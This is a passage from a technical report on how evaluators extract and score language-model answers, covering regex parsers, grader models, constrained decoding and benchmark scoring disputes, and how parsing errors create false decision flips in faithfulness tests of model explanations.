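A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of relying on fixed wordings. *My Answer is C* used one to read the models' text answers. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained another on about a million examples, each with a question, a model's reply and the correct answer. Their classifier has 210 million parameters, takes about 0.2 seconds per reply on a laptop processor, and outputs the probability that the reply is correct. On multiple-choice questions, it agreed with the reference labels 97.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the regex.

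Those reference labels came from a large language model. To check them, 11 people labelled a sample of 3,212 replies and agreed with the model on 97.5%.

To run the classifier less often, the researchers also tried using it only on replies where the regex had found nothing. Agreement on multiple-choice questions rose only from 88.8% to 90.5%, because this method could not correct the answers that the regex had misread, which caused most of the loss.

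A second language model can do the same job without special training if it is capable enough. On MMLU, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 agreed with the reference labels 98.6% of the time, but the 0.6-billion version agreed only 50.2% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. JudgeLM 33B, a model built for grading, reached 66.6%. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict did not improve their accuracy.

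This classifier and these judges grade a reply as correct or incorrect but don't identify the option it selects, which is a drawback for faithfulness testing. If a model's answer changes from one wrong option to another, both grades are "incorrect" and the tester misses the change. An altered question may also have no known correct answer. A tester could run the grader once per option, presenting each as the correct answer, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not test this.

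A faithfulness test needs a second model that extracts the answer from the first model's reply without grading it. FlagEvalMM, a program for evaluating models that handle images as well as text, includes a prompt for this. The prompt contains a reply to a maths problem and an instruction to output only the extracted answer, or only the letter if the problem is multiple choice.

Unlike a regex, a second model used to extract the answer may infer B from a reply that argues for B but never commits to an option. The decision would then be derived from the explanation being tested against it, so the two would agree automatically. Instructing the second model to return "none" unless the reply explicitly selects an option should reduce the problem, but the tester still has to check that the model follows the instruction.

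### When the alteration changes the parse rate

A parser's error rate can change with the prompt. This makes its errors harder to handle than errors at a stable rate would be, because faithfulness tests change the prompt.

In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) used two set-ups, one that shortened the question by deleting words and one that shortened the reply by telling the model to answer tersely. They tested eight models on five datasets in both set-ups. Even before any shortening, the parse rate was below 0.95 in 45 of the 80 combinations. They counted unparsed replies as wrong.

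The lowest parse rate was 3.7%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The prompt asked for an accurate and complete answer but did not specify a format, and the recorded accuracy was 1.0%. The same model scored 88.2% on the same questions when another prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final line with the answer. Under the first prompt, deleting words from the question appeared to raise accuracy from 1.0% to 6.0%, which Adeyemi and colleagues attribute to the parser.

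Gemma-4-E4B showed a larger apparent gain on science and mathematics questions. Its accuracy rose from 36.5% to 71.9% when it had to answer tersely, but the parse rate also rose, from 49% to 88%. Assuming the parser read the parsed replies correctly, the true accuracy of the ordinary replies could have been anywhere from 36.5%, if every unparsed reply was wrong, to 87.3%, if every one was right. Adeyemi and colleagues therefore report a gain from terse replies only when the parse rate for the ordinary replies was at least 95%.

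That rule is reasonable for measuring accuracy but too lenient for counting flips. With a parse rate of 0.95 on each side of the comparison, up to 10% of items can still be missing a decision, and the rule doesn't limit how many of the parsed answers are misread.

### How misreadings become label flips

In an invented test, a tester inserts an irrelevant word into each of 1,000 loan applications, and no decision changes. The replies do change slightly. More of them discuss both options before choosing, so the parser misreads 8% of the replies after the insertion, compared with 3% before. If the errors are independent and always produce another label, an item appears to flip when the parser misreads exactly one of its two replies:

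$$0.03 \times 0.92 + 0.97 \times 0.08 = 0.1052$$

About 105 of the 1,000 applications appear to flip. In another 0.24% of cases, the parser misreads both replies, and these cases also look like flips if the two wrong labels differ.

Parsing errors can lower or raise the faithfulness score, depending on the test. In a word-insertion test like the one by Atanasova and colleagues, about 10.5% of the explanations would fail for leaving out a word that had no effect. If the tester instead deletes the debts that an explanation cites and counts a flipped decision as a pass, the same errors make explanations seem more faithful than they are.

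If there are only two options and the insertion really changes 10% of the decisions, a tester with the same error rates would record flips in about 18.4% of them. Slightly more than half of those recorded flips would be false.

Parser errors can cancel out in a comparison of average accuracy, but they add up in a count of flips. If the parser misread 3% of replies before and 3% after, the average might not change, but 5.8% of items would appear to flip.

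Parsing errors before and after the alteration will often not be independent. A model that puts its answer in an unusual format before the alteration will probably do so afterwards, and the parser may make the same mistake twice. If the error rate is 3% before and 8% after, the share of items with a false flip could be as low as 5%, if every item misread before is misread the same way after, or as high as 11%, if the errors never fall on the same item. Repeated errors can also hide real flips, because a parser that picks up the same stray letter from both replies will record no change even if the model's answer changed.

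### What to do with replies that yield no answer

A benchmark can reasonably count unparsed replies as wrong because a model that gives no usable answer earns no credit. A faithfulness test compares two decisions with each other, so "wrong" is not a useful label for an unparsed reply. With that label, an unparsed second reply would count as a change if the first answer was correct and as no change if the first answer was incorrect.

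Dropping unparsed replies ensures that every remaining comparison is between two parsed decisions, but one missing decision removes the whole pair. If 5% of replies are missing before the alteration and 10% after, and the two are independent, the tester loses 14.5% of the pairs. The remaining pairs may also be unrepresentative. If adding an applicant's nationality makes a model refuse to decide, dropping that pair removes evidence that the nationality had an effect.

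These invented results for 1,000 items with four options show how much the choice can matter:

| Before the alteration | After the alteration | Items |
|---|---|---|
| An option | The same option | 840 |
| An option | A different option | 60 |
| An option | No answer found | 70 |
| No answer found | An option | 20 |
| No answer found | No answer found | 10 |

Dropping every pair with a missing decision gives a flip rate of 60 out of 900, or 6.7%. Treating "no answer" as another label gives 150 out of 1,000, or 15%. Replacing each missing decision with a random choice would give about 13.5%, because three quarters of the 100 incomplete pairs would appear to flip.

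It is best to keep unparsed replies as their own category and publish the full table, so that readers can compute either rate. The table should also separate refusals, replies that were cut off by the length limit, and replies that give an answer the parser missed. The last group contains decisions that a better parser or a human reader can recover. Garware and Zisad propose a similar rule for security benchmarks, under which evaluators must state, for any benchmark category with an accuracy below 50%, whether the model predicted wrongly, produced nothing or wrote something the parser failed to extract.

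### Checking a parser by hand

Researchers can estimate a parser's error rate by comparing its answers with human readings of a random sample of replies. The sample should include replies from before and after the alteration for every model and dataset, because error rates differ so much between them. The readers should not know what the parser returned, and they should be able to label a reply "none" or "unclear" as well as choose one of the answer options.

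Human labels are not perfect either. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined the 80 cases in which their human and model labels disagreed. In a third of them, a reader could reasonably judge the reply either way. Misreading by humans caused 19%, and misreading by the model caused 17%.

A parser can pass a check on a small sample and still produce many false flips. If a reader checks $n$ replies and finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 replies, that is 3%. If the parser were that inaccurate both before and after, 5.8% of items could appear to flip with no change in the model's answers. Checking 300 replies before and 300 after, and finding no errors, reduces this to about 2%.

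Sampling pairs of replies is more efficient than sampling single replies. A reader who sees both replies to an item can tell whether the decision changed, and the tester doesn't have to assume that the errors are independent. If there are only a hundred or so apparent flips, someone can read them all. The tester should also have someone read a random sample of the items that appear unchanged, because checking only the apparent flips would not find the ones the parser missed.

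## Allowing only valid answers during generation

A tester can avoid most parsing problems by restricting what the model can write. In constrained decoding, a program blocks every token that would break a set format or lead to an answer outside a fixed list, such as "A" and "B". The format is often JSON, which labels each piece of data with a field name, as in `{"reasoning": "...", "answer": "B"}`. A schema specifies which fields and values the output may contain.

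When a model can generate only valid answers, nearly every reply contains an answer that a simple program can read. That answer may differ from the one the model would have given without the restriction.

### Blocking tokens and rescaling the rest

At each step, the program sets the probability of every blocked token to zero, which is called masking. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again, which is called renormalisation:

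$$P_C(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[s_t \text{ allowed}]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s \text{ allowed}} P(s \mid x, s_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s_{<t}$ is the text so far, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a blocked one. $Z_t$ is the total probability the model gave to allowed tokens before masking.

Suppose the only valid answers are "A" and "B", but the model is about to refuse:

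| First token | Probability without the mask | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Sorry | 0.95 | 0 |

$Z_1$ is 0.05, so the program divides B's probability of 0.03 by 0.05, which gives B 60%. Greedy decoding now always returns B, and the output doesn't show that the model would probably have refused without the constraint.

When the answer is a single letter at the start of the reply, greedy decoding with a mask gives the same decision as first-token scoring, because dividing by $Z_1$ doesn't change which letter ranks highest. The mismatches that *My Answer is C* found between first tokens and text therefore apply to this kind of masking too.

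In a faithfulness test, masking can also turn two refusals into an apparent change of answer. If inserting an irrelevant word changes the probabilities of A and B to 0.03 and 0.02, the recorded decision changes from B to A, even though the model would very probably have refused both times.

A tester can watch for such cases by recording $Z_t$ when the model's interface gives enough probabilities to compute it. The tester can also add "cannot answer" to the list of valid answers, although this changes the question slightly. Some commercial systems keep refusals separate from answers. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide to the company's version of constrained decoding, explains that a program can detect when a model refuses for safety reasons.

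### Answers that take more than one token

With longer answers, masking can also change which valid answer is most likely. Suppose the only valid answers are X1 and Y1, each two tokens long. The model starts with X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4. The probability that the next token is 1 is only 0.1 after X, but 0.9 after Y.

At the first step, both X and Y are allowed, so masking changes nothing and X keeps its 60% probability. At the second step, 1 is the only allowed token, so its probability becomes 100% whichever letter came first.

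| Answer | Probability without the mask | Share of the probability of valid answers | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 14% | 60% |
| Y1 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 86% | 40% |

The model is six times as likely to write Y1 as X1 without the mask, but the mask makes X1 the more likely answer. When the model starts with X, it usually goes on to write something other than X1, but the mask allows only X1.

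This could happen in the loan example if the valid answers were "Approved" and "Refused". Without the mask, a model might write "Applicant has large debts", starting with the token "App". If the mask allows "App" as the start of "Approved", it then blocks the rest of "Applicant", and the program records an approval.

The alternative is to renormalise over whole answers instead of single tokens:

$$P(y \mid x, \text{valid}) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \text{ valid}} P(y' \mid x)}$$

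This calculation gives Y1 its 86%. It is impractical for a format that allows a huge number of outputs, so researchers have developed approximations. For a short list of answers, a tester can do it exactly by scoring each full answer with the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. One-token labels also avoid the problem, since there is no second step at which the model can get stuck.

### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

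Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that format restrictions hurt reasoning but could help with classification. Their strictest condition was JSON mode, a setting offered by model providers that makes a model reply in JSON, and they assumed that it works by masking. They compared it with free text, with instructions to use a format, and with a two-step method in which the model answers freely and then converts its answer. They used nine combinations of task and format wording and averaged the results. These are the accuracies in percent for free text and then for JSON mode:

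| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: school arithmetic | 76.6 → 29.9 | 89.3 → 47.8 | 74.7 → 65.4 |
| Last Letter: joining the last letters of four names | 56.7 → 1.8 | 65.4 → 0.7 | 70.1 → 7.6 |
| DDXPlus: choosing one of 49 diseases | 44.1 → 51.9 | 41.6 → 84.9 | 12.0 → 22.6 |
| MultiFin: sorting financial texts into five topics | 63.0 → 66.0 | 63.5 → 66.8 | 60.3 → 54.8 |

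Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helped with classification by restricting the possible answers. They found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance collapsed on Last Letter because every JSON-mode reply put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model had to answer before it could work through the names.

Another large drop in accuracy came when the prompt specified JSON fields. Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% on GSM8K in free text but 23.4% with the JSON prompt. This drop probably had more to do with parsing, since 60% of the replies to the JSON prompt had parsing errors. This condition did not use a mask, which would have prevented syntax errors.

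The company .txt, which sells structured-generation software, published a rebuttal on 20 November 2024. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, re-ran the three reasoning tasks with Llama-3-8B and found small gains from structured output:

| Task | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Last Letter | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Shuffled Objects: tracking a series of swaps | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Kurt objected mainly that the original prompts were unequal. The free-text prompt for Last Letter described the reply format in full. The JSON mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Comparing their results therefore can't separate the effect of the mask from the effect of the prompt.

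The rebuttal also questioned the parser. Tam and colleagues had used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the answers and called it a perfect text parser. Kurt took their recorded Llama-3-8B replies to one Last Letter prompt and scored them in three ways. A strict pattern gave an accuracy of 0.35, the Claude parser 0.57, and a set of more flexible patterns 0.61. The replies were the same each time, so the parser alone accounted for a difference of 26 points. (Kurt wrote the flexible patterns after looking at the replies that the strict one had missed, so they might do less well on other data.)

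When Kurt used the same prompt with and without masking, the differences were small. With masking, accuracy on Last Letter rose from 0.66 to 0.68 for a free-text prompt and from 0.73 to 0.77 for a JSON prompt. The test has 150 questions, so the larger gain is about six questions. These results are good evidence against the huge losses in the original study, but weak evidence that masking helps. The mask also restricted the answer to four letters, which gave the model information about the form of the correct answer.

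Tam and colleagues replied on the discussion page for *Let Me Speak Freely?* that free text could do just as well. Llama-3-8B scored 78.00% on Last Letter using free text with no solved example in the prompt, compared with 77.00% for Kurt's best structured result. It scored 57.33% with the prompt Kurt had examined, which contained one solved example. Across nine prompts, free text averaged 70.07% without an example and 44.64% with one. They added that structured generation was still worse on average across different prompts.

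The comparison between 78% and 77% again uses different prompts, so it shows that a model can do well on this task without a mask, but not that a mask does harm. The reply also shows that accuracy depends heavily on the prompt, since removing one example changed it by 20 points or more.

In December 2024, Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, re-ran the reasoning tasks on Gemini 1.5 Flash. At first, accuracy fell by more than ten points on every task when a schema enforced the format. The cause was Google's Python library, which sorted the fields alphabetically and so put "answer" before "reasoning". Castillo confirmed this with 100 randomly generated schemas, all of which came back in alphabetical order. Renaming "answer" to "solution" restored the intended order and removed the drop. (A later version of the library seems to have fixed the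 problem.)

With the fields in the right order and no solved examples in the prompt, the accuracies were:

| Task | Free text | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced by a schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.7% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Last Letter | 82.7% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| Shuffled Objects | 97.2% | 92.3% | 86.2% |

Castillo also ran each task with three solved examples. The enforced schema did worse than free text in five of the six comparisons, but the gap was large only on Shuffled Objects. The prompts still weren't identical, because the schema was in the prompt in the middle column and in the model's settings in the last one. Most of the large losses had disappeared, though the model may still have done worse on one task because of the enforced schema.

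### An answer field before the reasoning

Because each token depends only on the text before it, the order of the fields changes what a tester measures. If $r$ is the reasoning and $a$ is the answer, the two orders are:

$$\text{reasoning first:}\quad P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r) \qquad\qquad \text{answer first:}\quad P(a \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, a)$$

The answer can depend on the written reasoning only if the reasoning comes first. If the answer comes first, the tester measures what the model answers without writing any steps, and the "reasoning" explains an answer the model has already given.

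The second order is legitimate if the tester wants to study explanations written after a decision. But it rules out testing the reasoning field for causal faithfulness, because the reasoning would have to come before the answer to affect it. A tester who doesn't notice that the fields have switched places might edit the reasoning, see that the recorded answer stays the same, and conclude that the model ignores its reasoning.

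In a typical pipeline, a program looks up each JSON field by name, so the order of the fields doesn't affect later steps and a wrong order is easy to miss. Testers should therefore keep the raw output and check the order there. A mask reliably enforces the order it is given, whether that order is right or wrong.

Many newer models can write a separate reasoning trace before the structured reply begins. When they do, even an answer in the first field comes after some reasoning. An explanation field after the answer is then a second account of the decision, and testing that field doesn't show whether the earlier trace is faithful.

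### Separating the mask from the instruction

The dispute left open how much of the change in accuracy comes from masking rather than from asking for a format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested this by giving six open-weight models the same prompt with and without a mask. They used four formats and questions from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. For comparison, the models also answered a free-form prompt that didn't mention a format.

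| Condition | Outputs in a valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form prompt | Not applicable | 61.5% |
| Prompt asks for a format, no mask | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Same prompt, with a mask | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for a format reduced accuracy by 4.2 points, and masking reduced it by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues found statistically significant losses in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of those 39, the loss was already there without the mask.

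They also measured how often a correct free-form answer became wrong when the prompt asked for a format. This happened 24.1% of the time without the mask and 25.9% with it, rates far higher than the drop in average accuracy. If both averages cover the same questions, about 15% of all answers went from right to wrong without the mask. Accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, so about 11% must have gone from wrong to right.

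Some of those changes were random because the researchers drew one reply per question at a temperature of 1. The similar rates don't show that masked and unmasked replies agree, and neither do similar accuracies.

The choice of scorer also affected this study's results. On the mathematics questions, the average loss was 10.1 points with a rule-based scorer and 6.6 with a language model that compared each reply with the correct answer. The rule-based scorer missed correct answers in unfamiliar notation, such as "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where the answer key had "3,5,7", and it did so more often in structured replies.

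Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did about as well with a requested format as without one, or better. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano also coped well with format instructions alone, but its accuracy collapsed when masking was used with formats other than JSON. In XML, another notation with labelled fields, its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59.4 points with the mask and by 2.7 without it. A mask that accepts any text in the answer field ensures only that the field is present, and the model filled it with placeholders such as a sentence about proceeding to solve the problem. With the same XML prompt and mask, the older gpt-5-nano scored 86.7%, while gpt-5.4-nano scored 29.5%.

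Other results are also mixed. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites one study in which strictly enforcing a schema lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points, and another that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models but frequently hurt instruction-tuned models on generation tasks. Evaluators can't assume that a mask will affect different models in the same way.

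### A proof about accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that people wrongly blame masking for losses caused by prompts and output formats. They distinguish three types of constraint. A format constraint requires a structure such as JSON but accepts any text as the answer. A validity constraint also limits the answer itself, for example to an integer from 0 to 999. A reasoning constraint controls the reasoning trace, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step".

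They prove that masking the answer can't reduce expected accuracy under certain conditions. The proof holds the prompt $x$ and the reasoning trace $R$ fixed. If $Y^*$ is the correct answer, its probability under the mask is

$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_t Z_t^*}$$

where $Z_t^*$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$, given that the model has written the correct answer up to that point. No $Z_t^*$ can be greater than one, so dividing by their product can't make the probability smaller.

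The first assumption is that the mask allows the correct answer. If it didn't, masking could reduce the probability of a correct answer to zero. The second assumption, needed only to prove that accuracy rises, is that the mask blocks at least one token with positive probability somewhere along the path to the correct answer.

The example with X1 and Y1 satisfies both assumptions, whichever answer is correct. Masking raises expected accuracy from 0.36 to 0.40 if Y1 is correct, and from 0.06 to 0.60 if X1 is correct. The theorem holds either way, but masking changes the more likely answer from Y1 to X1. Invalid outputs had a total probability of 0.58, and masking moved 0.54 of that to X1 and 0.04 to Y1.

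The proof therefore supports masking as a way to avoid losing accuracy. But a faithfulness test needs the masked answer to be the one the model would have given without masking, and the proof doesn't show that.

Greedy decoding partly guarantees that property. If the model would have written a valid output without the mask, each token in that output was the most likely of all tokens and was also allowed, so it is still the most likely after masking. The mask can therefore change only outputs that would have been invalid. With sampling, however, masking can shift probability between valid answers, as it did between X1 and Y1.

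A small experiment by Nguyen and colleagues fits this reasoning. Four models classified film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only those two words left the accuracy of three models unchanged and raised the fourth from 94.6% to 94.8%. When the prompt stayed the same but the mask allowed only ten other words, such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Critical", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. A fall of 9.2 points means that changing the allowed words switched at least 9.2% of the verdicts between positive and negative.

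### Matched prompts and altered answers

Nguyen and colleagues used eleven open-weight models, ten to solve the tasks and one to extract answers in a two-step method. In their main experiments, masking matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and the required format stayed the same. These are the accuracies on Last Letter for five of the models, which reasoned freely and then wrote the answer in JSON:

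| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

The format constraint made little difference because the models usually wrote correct JSON without it. Almost all the improvement came from the validity constraint, which allowed only answers of exactly four letters.

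Some of that improvement was harmless tidying. One model wrote "H E N E", and the constraint removed the spaces. In another case, the model correctly listed the last letters as a, a, d and y but gave "aaday" as its final answer. Under the constraint, the recorded answer was "aady", which is correct.

This helps someone who wants correct answers, but in a faithfulness test it hides a mismatch between the model's reasoning and the answer it actually stated. The reasoning supports "aady", the model wrote "aaday", and the constraint makes the recorded decision agree with the reasoning. The same repair could make a model's reasoning traces look more closely connected to its answers than they are.

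Strict scoring accounts for some of the other gains. When Gemma2-9B had to put both its reasoning and its answer in JSON, its accuracy on GSM8K was 0% without a mask and 86.7% with format and validity constraints. Only 0.2% of the unmasked replies counted as valid, so the 0% is almost no evidence about the model's arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues counted JSON inside a Markdown code block as a failure, for example, even though many programs can read it. They argue that the scorer should accept exactly the formats that the mask allows.

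This probably explains part of the difference from the results of Lee and colleagues, who gave credit for correct answers in an invalid format. Strict scoring rejects those answers, so a mask raises the score by converting them to a valid format. Lenient scoring already counts them, which leaves less for the mask to improve. The first assumption of the proof also fails under lenient scoring if the mask blocks the form of the model's correct answer.

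The proof covers less when a mask applies to the reasoning as well as to the answer. If the mask blocks the first token of a reply, the rest of the reply can change, including the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues accept that they can't predict how this will affect accuracy. Making Qwen3.5-4B start with "Let's think step by step" lowered its accuracy on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, from 62.2% to 55.6%, but the same opening raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 81.9% to 84.3%.

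These studies measured accuracy and valid formatting, but none scored an explanation's faithfulness with and without a mask, so their evidence about faithfulness tests is indirect. A tester who uses greedy decoding can limit the risk by first generating every reply without a mask and checking which ones are valid. If 10% of replies are invalid before the alteration and 15% after it, a mask could change a decision in up to 25% of the pairs. The tester can read the invalid replies or record them as non-answers, and the rest don't need a mask.

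## Benchmark disputes caused by different ways of scoring answers

Most disagreements about how to read a model's answer appear only in the methods sections of papers. A few have become public disputes, usually because a leaderboard (a ranking of models by benchmark score) showed scores that didn't match those reported elsewhere. Nobody in these disputes was testing explanations, so they are only indirect evidence about faithfulness tests. But they show how easily people can run the same model on the same questions and attribute different answers to it.

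### The 2023 dispute over MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that its MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA models were far below those in Meta's own paper. The company behind the leaderboard investigated, and Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes the result. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's evaluation program, the LM Evaluation Harness. Meta had adapted the original MMLU code, which came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Hugging Face ran both programs on the same eight models, along with a third program, Stanford University's HELM. Each one read the answer differently:

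- The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest.
- HELM had the model generate its answer and checked whether it was the correct letter.
- The Harness compared the probabilities of full answers, each made up of a letter and its text, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

The first two readings differ when the model's most likely next token isn't an option letter. In Hugging Face's example, that token is "Zygote". The original code ignores that token and can still credit the model with the right letter, but HELM marks the answer wrong.

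| Model | Likeliest of four letters (original) | Generated letter (HELM) | Likeliest full answer (Harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

LLaMA-65B lost about 15 points when the Harness scored full answers instead of letters. It beat Falcon-40B by 7 or 8 points under the two methods that scored letters, but trailed it by 4 when full answers were scored. GPT-NeoX-20B improved from close to the 25% expected from guessing on letters to 33% on full answers. Qian and colleagues similarly found that small base models do better when the tester scores the text of the answers instead of the letters.

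The options were already in the prompt, so after writing a letter the model mostly had to copy the text next to it. That copying isn't certain, though, and it can change the decision. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.40 and C a probability of 0.30. If it then copies A's text exactly with probability 0.5 and C's with probability 0.8, the full answers have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.24. The original code would record A and the Harness would record C. (These numbers are invented.)

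### How much the prompts contributed

The three programs also worded their prompts slightly differently. HELM and the Harness put "Question:" before the question, and HELM had an extra space. The Harness added "Choices:" before the options and left out an opening line that named the subject. All three gave the model five solved examples, though perhaps not in the same order.

Some of these details must have affected the scores. If the correct letter is the most likely of all tokens, it is also the most likely of the four letters, so on identical prompts the original code should never give a lower score than HELM. Yet it scored Falcon-40B 1.3 points lower and Falcon-7B 2.4 points lower, so something other than the scoring rule must account for at least those gaps.

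The two letter readings differed by at most 2.4 points on each of the eight models, while LLaMA-65B lost 15 points under the full-answer reading. The scoring rule probably caused most of that loss, but Hugging Face didn't try the full-answer rule with the original prompt, so the missing subject line or the word "Choices:" could also have contributed.

The dispute ended when volunteers updated the Harness to work like the original code and match its scores, and Hugging Face began running all the models again. This made the leaderboard comparable with Meta's paper but left open which scoring method is best. Hugging Face considered favouring the method with the highest average score, which would have been the original. But it worried that comparing only four letters may help weak models too much, because it rules out every other reply, and that companies offering models over the internet don't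 always reveal the probabilities.

An older HELM method for multiple-choice questions compared token probabilities, though HELM's MMLU code already read a generated letter in 2023. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang explain that they moved away from probabilities because many newer services, such as Anthropic's for Claude 3, don't provide them. On the new leaderboard, launched in 2024, every model writes its answer letter as text.

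Claude 3 answered in complete sentences, so Mai and Liang had to add the instruction "Answer with only a single letter" for that model. This let them read every model's answer in the same way, but it meant that the prompt's wording was no longer identical across models.

### Correct answers that scored as wrong

Hugging Face had another problem when it added DROP to its leaderboard. In this benchmark, a model reads a paragraph and then counts, sorts or calculates with the facts in it. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including many that did well on other benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* describes two faults in the scoring program.

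One scoring error occurred when the program converted the reply and the correct answer to a standard form before comparing their words. It changed a correct answer of "10" to "10.0". If the model wrote "10" followed by a line break instead of a space, the program didn't recognise it as a number and left it as "10". The two no longer matched, so the model got no credit for a correct reply.

The other fault was that the program stopped the model at the first full stop. An answer of 12.25 ended at "12", and none of the five models that Hugging Face and its partners examined closely got a single decimal answer right. The rule also penalised good models for imitating the solved examples. After a correct answer, such a model would start writing the next passage and carry on until it reached a full stop. DROP's main score, F1, combines precision (the share of the reply's words that are in the correct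 answer) with recall (the share of the correct answer's words that are in the reply). Under the usual formula, a correct one-word answer in a ten-word reply scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 0.18$$

When Hugging Face cut the stored replies at the first line break and rescored them, the results correlated well with the models' scores on other benchmarks. This removed the extra words but couldn't restore the missing decimals. A full correction would have required rerunning more than half of the examples, so Hugging Face took DROP off the leaderboard. A related fault in GSM8K was that the program stopped models at a colon. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* says this unfairly lowered the scores of many models that write long answers.

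In a faithfulness test, stopping a reply too early can hide the fact that the model gave a different answer. If an alteration changes a model's answer from 12.25 to 12.75 but each reply is stopped at the decimal point, the program records 12 both times.

The leaderboard's scores for MATH suffered from a strict format. Models had to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A program then converted the answer to a mathematical expression and compared it with the correct one. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures at every step:

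| Step | Example | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | A reply that ends with 5 in a LaTeX box | The program found no answer |
| Converting it | "100%" | The program couldn't interpret the symbol |
| Comparing it | 1/3 and 0.333333 | The program treated them as different |

Hugging Face replaced the evaluator and re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted, using the 1,324 hardest problems. The average model gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled because those models usually put their answers in boxes. The order of the top 20 on MATH changed completely. In the overall ranking, some models rose 200 places or more, but the top four stayed the same.

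The same scoring rule can also affect closely related models very differently. In April 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice replies in the form "The best answer is A". This raised Llama 4 Scout's score on the company's index from 36 to 43, but Llama 4 Maverick's only from 49 to 50, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

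*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only the rule for extracting answers. Qwen3-8B answered 1,319 GSM8K questions once, and three rules were applied to the same replies. Accuracy was 90.37% when the rule took the last number, 87.87% when it took the number after four hash signs, and 54.59% when it looked for certain phrases or an equals sign. The first and third rules therefore extracted different answers on at least 35.8% of the questions.

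### A leaderboard that mixed two readings

A recent correction shows that the problem persists. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Taiwanese exam questions and everyday knowledge. Its prompt asks for the answer in a LaTeX box, and its stated rule was to count a reply without one as wrong. Until 14 October 2026, however, its public leaderboard used pattern matching when the box was missing and, as a last resort, accepted any option letter in the text.

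This fallback favored models that didn't follow the format. One model used the box on only 6% of exam questions but ranked two places above a model that used it on 95%. When Huang and colleagues applied the strict rule to every model, 185 of 215 published scores changed, 49 of them by more than ten points. The leaderboard now shows scores under both rules. An 8-billion-parameter model from the Taiwanese TAIDE family scores 16.5% on the exam questions under the strict rule and 47.9% under the lenient one.

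Such a fallback can create false flips in a faithfulness test. If an alteration makes the model leave out the box, the program uses different rules to read the decisions before and after the alteration, and a table of final labels would not show this.

Huang and colleagues also describe a case in which the parser couldn't read a model's answers because they used the wrong labels. An early prompt illustrated the format with 甲, the first in a traditional Chinese series of ordinals. Mistral-Large-675B copied this and answered with the Chinese ordinals instead of A to D. It scored 58.2%, the lowest in the group. In one subject, 827 of its 828 unparsed replies were real answers written with these ordinals.

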